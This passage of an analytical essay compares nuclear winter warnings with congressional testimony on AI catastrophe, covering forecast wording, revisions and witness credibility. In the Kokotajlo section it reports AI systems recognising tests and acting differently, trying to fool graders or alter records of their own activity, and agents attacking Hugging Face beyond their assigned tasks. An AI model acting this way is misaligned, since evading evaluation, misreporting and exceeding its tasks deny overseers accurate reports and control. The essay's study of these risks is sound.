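None of these experiments tested lawmakers. The participants read a short text and answered questions straight afterwards. A member of Congress hears an opposing witness in the same room, has staff who can check a claim, and may already have voted on the weapons in question. Staff might think better of a witness who gives a careful range, but an opponent might use the same range to argue for doing nothing, much as Weinberger did with the uncertainties in 1985. Thürmer and colleagues cite survey figures suggesting that party would matter too, with about 67 percent of Democrats and 35 percent of Republicans saying scientists should take an active part in policy debates.

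None of the experiments followed a forecast until it failed. Participants judged Wilson before anyone could know whether he was right, whereas viewers of *Nightline* could compare Sagan's forecast for Kuwait with the next summer's weather. A stated range might protect a scientist whose central estimate proves wrong, or people might remember only its frightening end. The experiments also did not test whether the public treats a correction as honesty or as failure when scientists revise a warning themselves, as Thompson and Schneider did.

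### The years without research

The opposite error also had a cost. Researchers stopped publishing just as they were starting to work out how long the cold would last, a question the milder models had left open. Scouras and colleagues describe work from the early 1990s that modeled the atmosphere together with an ocean and covered a longer period. It predicted average land cooling of 10 to 20 °C, seas as much as 5 °C colder even 20 months after the smoke went up, and the collapse of monsoons. The United States and Russia still had thousands of warheads when publication stopped.

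India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998 and fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir the following year. No comprehensive study of how a nuclear war between them would affect the climate existed until 2007, when Robock's group predicted severe effects. The Los Alamos team disputes that prediction, but neither government had any estimate to consider during the crisis.

Continuing the research would have been cheap. At the Defense Department's 1985 rate of $1.5 million a year, 15 more years would have cost about $22 million, before inflation. The money could have paid for the surveys of urban fuel and measurements of smoke that researchers still lack.

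*What is the role of scientists in meeting the environmental challenges* suggests that scientists who judge a threat to be extreme might lose as much credibility by staying out of advocacy as by "crying wolf". That is plausible for nuclear winter, but the long gap in research had a more practical effect on credibility. It left so few specialists that Scouras and colleagues worry the only people competent to review a new paper may be its authors' collaborators or rivals.

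## What overclaiming could cost witnesses who warn of AI catastrophe

Since 2023, researchers and company executives have been telling Congress that AI could cause mass deaths or even human extinction. Like Sagan, they have to decide how firmly to state their warnings. Commentators disagree about whether exaggeration or understatement would do more harm.

### Alarm, understatement and the choice of comparison

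In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI was already doing harm, and called stories of existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival) "fearmongering". They also suspected that such talk helped technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. The journalist Kevin Roose has described the loss of credibility as a "crying wolf problem", in which companies keep releasing new systems, the world does not end, and people start to discount the predictions. A harmless chatbot this year does not disprove a warning about the next two decades, but listeners may feel that it does.

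Huw Price, a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thinks understatement is the greater danger. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, Price (2023) argued that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price's example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. NASA's managers aimed for a 1-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while the agency's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. The day before the 1986 launch, a contractor's managers overruled engineers who warned that cold could make the rocket seals fail, and seven people died.

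Price offers commercial aviation's rate of serious accidents, roughly one per ten million flights, as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that might kill everyone. On this view, people can ask others to take the danger seriously without showing that it is likely, and anyone who wants to set it aside must show that it is extremely unlikely.

Price's rule is about when a government should start to consider a risk. A witness can accept it and still overclaim by calling a catastrophe likely when the evidence shows only that it is possible. The rule is less useful for choosing a response, because almost any extinction scenario that experts cannot rule out would meet a threshold of one in ten million, and some of the remedies carry risks of their own.

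In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack replied in *Today's AI Threat* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024) that the usual comparison with nuclear war treats AI as a sudden blow, like a missile attack. They think AI is more like nuclear winter, because they expect it to disrupt global systems in complex ways that are hard to predict. Their examples are disinformation, polarisation on social media, and synthetic images and video that damage democratic debate.

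The comparison with nuclear winter suits some AI dangers better than others. Most of the deaths in Xia's famine study came from lost harvests and halted trade, and disinformation also does its damage indirectly. But disinformation builds up without a single trigger like the war that starts a nuclear winter. An engineered pandemic would be more like an attack, and AI systems that escape human control have no close nuclear counterpart.

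Witnesses have used other nuclear comparisons. At a Senate hearing in July 2023, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio outlined a regime like the international rules on nuclear technology, according to the Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons*. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, used the example of reactor safety. He said the standard had risen from one major core accident in 10,000 years to one in 10 million as engineers came to understand their materials and designs. A witness's nuclear comparison could therefore refer to a war, a treaty, a power station or a famine, and each suggests a different law.

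### Amodei on biological weapons, July 2023

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, testified beside Bengio and Russell before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee on 25 July 2023. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) described a six-month study by Anthropic and biosecurity experts. Some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that isn't on Google or in textbooks, and the study found that AI systems could already fill in some of those steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating to the systems expected in two to three years suggested "a substantial risk" that AI would fill in all the missing pieces if companies and governments did not put guardrails in place.

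The claim had a date, a degree of confidence and a condition, but *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) shows that some of these were dropped at the hearing.

| Speaker or writer | When | How likely | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, written testimony | 2 to 3 years | "Substantial risk" | If guardrails are missing |
| Amodei, opening statement | 2 to 3 years | "Substantial risk" | None |
| Amodei, answering a question | 2 to 3 years | "Likely" | None |
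| Senator Richard Blumenthal, opening the hearing | 2 years, perhaps less | Presented as expected | None |
| Indianapolis Business Journal | "As little as two years" | "Could" happen | None |

Amodei's written claim was careful, but his spoken one went further than the study he described. He said "likely," which is stronger than "a substantial risk," and he left out that the risk depended on missing guardrails, so a senator who had not read the written version would not have known this. Sagan had likewise left the ocean correction out of his 1984 testimony.

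Senators could not check the evidence either. Amodei described the findings only "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered private briefings. He had a good reason, since a full account might help somebody make a weapon, but the subcommittee had to rely on a company's summary of its own study.

The forecast also depended on extrapolation. Amodei wrote that the power of an AI system is roughly the product of the number of chips that train it, the speed of those chips and the efficiency of the algorithms. He estimated that the number of chips was growing by 2 to 5 times a year, that their speed doubled every one to two years, and that efficiency doubled every year:

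slowest growth = 2 × √2 × 2 ≈ 5.7 times a year

fastest growth = 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 times a year

Two years at the slowest rate gives a 32-fold increase, and three years at the fastest gives an 8,000-fold one. The higher figure is 250 times the lower, a wider spread than the factor of 80 in Levi and Rothman's smoke estimates. Amodei also gave no formula for turning extra computing power into the ability to guide someone through making a pathogen, so the most important step rested on judgement.

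The three years ended in July 2026. The best evidence that the timing was about right comes from Anthropic, which released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in May 2025, saying it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons. But Anthropic was in effect judging its own forecast, and "cannot rule out" is much weaker than a finding that the model supplies every missing piece. The absence of an attack would not refute Amodei either, because his written forecast was about what would happen without guardrails, and companies have since added some.

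### Bengio's range and a senator's summary

Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, was less precise about dates. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he told senators that he and other leading researchers had once thought AI was decades or even centuries away from matching human abilities, but now thought it might take a few years or a few decades. The shorter estimate, about five years, worried him because it would leave too little time to prepare.

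Later in the hearing Blumenthal said the witnesses all seemed to agree that superhuman AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away". None of them had said that. Amodei placed the risks from truly autonomous systems further off than the biological ones, though perhaps not by much. Bengio said he agreed about the timeline, but added that it could also be "a couple of decades" because nobody can predict research.

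Bengio's range cannot be proved wrong until the 2040s, so little of it can be checked yet. It was an honest estimate, and he also told the senators which end mattered for policy and why. Sagan made a similar argument when he wrote that it was wise to contemplate the worst, but Bengio also stated the mild end.

Bengio was less careful about the benefits of regulation. He said that by his calculations the right rules could make a rogue AI less likely "by maybe a factor of a hundred". He did not explain the calculation in his answer, and it is hard to see how anyone could have done one without an agreed probability to divide by a hundred. Like Sagan's threshold, the number was a rough personal estimate that lawmakers could mistake for a finding.

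### Kokotajlo on automated research, September 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo testified on 30 September 2026 to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, who had questioned Amodei at a different subcommittee in 2023. Kokotajlo used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI and resigned, partly to speak more freely. He now leads the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit. In his opening statement, posted as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo 2026), he said that AI already writes almost all the code at the leading companies, which are now trying to automate the rest of the research process. He guessed that they had about a 50 percent chance of succeeding by the end of 2028.

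He expected people to lose track of what their systems were doing once that happened, and gave three reasons. AI systems increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so their behaviour in tests is a weaker guide to how they behave elsewhere. Researchers used to learn a good deal by reading the reasoning a model writes out before answering, but he thought this method was becoming less reliable. Systems are also getting better at hacking, and some have already tried to fool graders or alter records of their own activity.

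Much of Kokotajlo's evidence was about recent events, and Sagan had nothing comparable to show Congress. About a thousand AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Kokotajlo said they knew this was outside their assigned tasks. The systems had apparently been through alignment training, which is meant to make them act as their developers intend, and had scored reasonably well on alignment tests. Kokotajlo said that there had been several such incidents, and that the outside evaluator METR could investigate only one, with six days on site.

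Kokotajlo labelled his date as a personal guess and gave it a probability, which is better practice than Sagan's in 1984. He was less careful about what would follow. He called the automation of research "a recipe for disaster" without saying how probable disaster was, and said that behaviour in tests would soon provide "almost no evidence" about new situations. The Hugging Face attack supports the claim that AI agents can pursue goals nobody gave them, but it does not show that more capable agents would escape control for good. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, current systems were not capable of causing humanity to lose control.

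Kokotajlo kept his recommendations separate from his findings. He recommended much more transparency and moving computing power away from AI research, which by recent estimates uses around half of the total at OpenAI and Anthropic. He suggested reducing that share to 10 percent, for example, which would be a fivefold cut. At the rates Amodei gave in 2023, the number and speed of chips together grew between 2.8 and 10 times a year. The cut would therefore set a company back by roughly 8 to 19 months if research depended only on computing power. Kokotajlo gave no estimate of the delay, and a legislator would need one to weigh the benefit against the drawbacks.

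### A forecast that moved later and then earlier

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts in both directions. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an uncontrolled superintelligence destroys humanity. The following January, newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had changed his mind. The Irish Examiner, in *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, said he had "rolled back" his timeline because AI would take longer to code on its own than he had first predicted.

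The AI Futures Project objected that the newspaper articles contained substantial errors. Its post *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explained that reporters had compared an old mode with a new median. The mode is the most likely year, and the median is the year by which the chance reaches 50 percent. If a forecaster gives a milestone a 20 percent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 percent in 2028, 12 percent in 2029, 10 percent in 2030, and spreads the rest over later years, the mode is 2027 but the median is 2030. Comparing the two would suggest a three-year delay even if the forecast had not changed.

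Reporters made the same kind of mistake when they compared the TTAPS figure for a planet without oceans with later averages that included coasts. But the project conceded that it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently, and it had also put a single year in the title of its best-known work.

The forecasts then moved earlier. Two of the project's milestones matter here. An Automated Coder is an AI so good that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. A Superhuman AI Researcher is an AI that a company would prefer, with no human researchers, to a team of the world's best researchers without AI.

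| Published in 2026 | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April | Automated Coder, median | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April | Automated Coder, median | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% before 2029 | Later than Kokotajlo |
| November | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explained the April change in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, relying mainly on METR's measure of the length of coding task that AI can complete. Kokotajlo now thought this length was doubling every 4 months, down from his earlier estimate of 5.5. He also lowered the length an Automated Coder would need to manage from three years of work to one, because a new model had impressed him. This change removes about 1.6 doublings, or some six months at the new rate, so a good part of the revision came from his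 impression of that model.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their forecast dates slightly earlier and improved their methods. In their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they estimated that real events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*, up from roughly 65 percent in April.

The large change came on 10 November, six weeks after Kokotajlo's testimony. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times, which matches 2^0.8. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. All of them now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately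 slowed down. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

The new forecast relies heavily on METR's report. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, which the same calculation converts to an AI contribution of 1.2 to 2.4 times. Other methods in the update, such as extending the recent trend in research ability, also gave dates of 2027 or 2028, but most of them used the same few months of data.

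Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter urgent. They warned that their modelling might contain errors and asked readers for corrections. Critics complained in 1983 that Sagan sought publicity before review, and a sceptic could say the same of Lifland and colleagues. But anyone can change the assumptions of their model on a public website, whereas Sagan would not release the transcript of the meeting that reviewed his.

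Revising in both directions is good evidence that the forecasters follow the data and are not simply pushing for alarm, but it is weaker evidence that they can see far ahead, since an estimate that shifts by a year or more within three months is of little use for planning. Forecasters also err in the opposite direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that as a group they had overshot, though not by enough to justify much change in their views.

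### How the two kinds of warning differ

Experts on nuclear winter and experts on AI catastrophe have both warned legislators of an unprecedented disaster and recommended a contested policy. But the two dangers differ in ways that affect what a witness can responsibly say.

| | Nuclear winter | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Tests short of disaster | Volcanoes, wildfires and the Kuwait fires test parts of the theory | Dated forecasts of AI abilities can fail in public; forecasts of extinction cannot |
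| Where witnesses work | Universities, NASA, weapons laboratories and the Pentagon | Often the companies that build the systems, or nonprofits led by their former staff |
| Causal model | Seven factors from weapons to soot, followed by a climate model | None that researchers agree on |
| Speed of new evidence | Fuel in cities still poorly known after 40 years | The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts in April, August and November 2026 |

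Some AI forecasts that name a date will soon be tested. Anthropic has predicted extremely capable AI by early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research expected this to be clearly proven false by the middle of that year. It also pointed out that Anthropic had not made its probability clear, though some of its statements sounded like more than 50 percent. A company that never states a probability can claim success if its forecast comes true and say it was only a possibility if it does not. Redwood's forecast may turn out to be the wrong one.

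A correct forecast of AI's abilities would not confirm the forecast of catastrophe. If AI replaces human researchers in 2027, Kokotajlo will have been right about the technology, but people might still keep control of it. Climate modellers had the same problem, since good tests of how soot cools the ground did not show how much soot a war would make.

The interests of AI witnesses are harder to judge than those of weapons scientists, who had an obvious reason to doubt that their product could end civilisation. In 2023, Hawley pressed Amodei about Google's investment in Anthropic. Amodei thought the stake was in the "low double digits" and confirmed that press reports of $300 million were broadly correct. An executive who warns about AI may be harming his own company by inviting regulation, or helping it by advertising how powerful its products are and supporting rules that smaller rivals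 cannot afford. In his written testimony, Amodei did address why he was building something he considered so dangerous, saying that the benefits would be great, that adversaries would otherwise lead, and that safety research needs the most advanced systems.

This problem continued at a June 2026 hearing on AI and cybersecurity, where the witnesses included a vice president of Google and the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *ICYMI* (2026). Bengio told senators in 2023 that academic researchers without commercial ties, who have reputations to protect, are a good yardstick. But outsiders often lack access to the strongest systems, as METR's six days on the premises suggest. Former employees such as Kokotajlo know more than academics and have fewer commercial ties than executives, though people who resign in protest are not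 a random sample of the staff.

The most important difference may be that estimates of AI risk lack a causal model. Because nuclear winter researchers multiply the same factors, Livermore could show that much of the disagreement between Los Alamos and Rutgers was about how much fuel burns. No one can trace disagreements this way among published estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. Axios lists 99.99 percent from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, around 20 percent from Elon Musk and 10 to 25 percent from Amodei. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, considers an AI catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some of these people mean extinction, and others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the same award, has said 10 to 20 percent, but also that anyone who gives such a number is "just making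 a wild guess".

New York City lawmakers faced the same difficulty in October 2026. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reported that former insiders told the City Council a loss of control was more likely than not, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not say how large the risk was. The AI Futures Project's model is the closest equivalent to the soot calculation, since readers can change its inputs, but it forecasts when AI will reach certain abilities, not what systems with those abilities will do.

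### What the warnings have cost so far

The evidence that warnings of AI extinction do harm is thin. The best test of whether they distract people from present dangers is a set of three online experiments that Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich published in 2025. The experiments together had 10,800 participants, who read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more. This counts against the complaint by *Nature*'s editors that doomsday talk pushes aside today's harms, at least for the public. But the experiments measured concern, not trust in scientists, and reading a headline influences people much less than years of news coverage.

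There is no good study of how failed AI forecasts affect legislators, and it is hard to find well-documented cases of a lawmaker rejecting an AI warning because an earlier one had failed. Recent warnings have attracted lawmakers. In September 2026 two Anthropic researchers warned that AI could lead to human extinction, and within days a growing number of American lawmakers were calling for new rules, according to BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn of human extinction* (2026). In *The Race to Stop an AI From Destroying Mankind*, Senator Adam Schiff (2026) wrote that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had warned AI could destroy humanity within a decade, and he urged Congress to act.

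The attention a warning gets at first reveals little about whether it will later hurt the witness's credibility. Congress also gave nuclear winter plenty of attention from 1983 to 1985, and Sagan's critics could not use his failed Kuwait forecast against him until 1991. Among AI forecasts, those that name 2027 are the most likely to be used in the same way. If 2027 ends without anything like a Superhuman AI Researcher, opponents of regulation will be able to quote the November update to Congress, and few will mention that it assumed no deliberate slowdown. If companies do slow down, the forecasters can reasonably point to that assumption, but they will sound evasive.

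Newspapers gave a small preview of this harm in January 2026, when they treated a later forecast date as a retreat from the warning itself. A danger expected in 2030 is hardly less serious than one expected in 2027, and by November the same forecasters again expected the key step in 2027.

### What witnesses can do

A witness who gives a date should also give its probability and say whether the date is a median or the single most likely year. Kokotajlo's "about 50% chance by end of 2028" did this in a few words. The title *AI 2027* gave neither, and the project later had to publish an explanation.

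The conditions on a forecast belong in spoken testimony as well as written testimony. Amodei needed only to add "if companies and governments put no safeguards in place" to his opening statement. A witness can prepare by choosing the assumption that most affects the estimate and stating it in the same sentence as the number.

Findings and recommendations are easier to judge when witnesses present them separately. Amodei and Kokotajlo both did this well, setting out the danger first and then their proposals. Separating the two also makes it easier to see that witnesses tend not to say how much a proposal would reduce the danger. It is better to admit that nobody knows than to claim a hundredfold reduction.

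Corrections have to reach the people who heard the original claim. Bengio corrected Blumenthal on the spot, and the AI Futures Project published its new forecast within weeks of METR's estimate. But a blog post does not amend a hearing record, and a senator who relies on the September testimony will be using a forecast Kokotajlo has since replaced. A short letter to the subcommittee with the old figure, the new one and the reason for the change would fix this. Witnesses should also send such letters when the danger recedes, because a forecaster who reports only bad news will look like a campaigner.

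Amodei could not publish the details of his company's biological study, but secret evidence still needs outside review, and private briefings for individual senators are a poor substitute. A panel with access to secret material, like the National Academies' committee on nuclear war, could examine companies' tests of dangerous abilities. It could also look at incidents like the Hugging Face attack without depending on OpenAI for access.

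The usual objection is that Congress ignores hedged warnings. Schneider's dilemma was about the same pressure, and recent events give the objection some support. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, then at Anthropic, wrote that "No other human activity poses this level of danger", and Axios soon explained to its readers how AI might kill people. Three years earlier, Hawley had complained that senators talked constantly about regulating large technology companies but passed nothing, and the measured testimony he heard that day did not quickly change that. But the September warnings also came after three more years of progress in AI, so their timing may have mattered more than their blunt wording.

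A carefully worded forecast can still be frightening, such as an even chance that machines will run AI research within about two years, or a 10 percent chance of extinction as estimated by someone who builds the technology. Van der Bles and colleagues found that giving a numerical range reduces trust in a speaker only slightly. But members of Congress mostly hear the range only once. Blumenthal had dropped the long end of Bengio's range before the hearing was over, so a witness who wants legislators to remember the whole range may have to repeat it.
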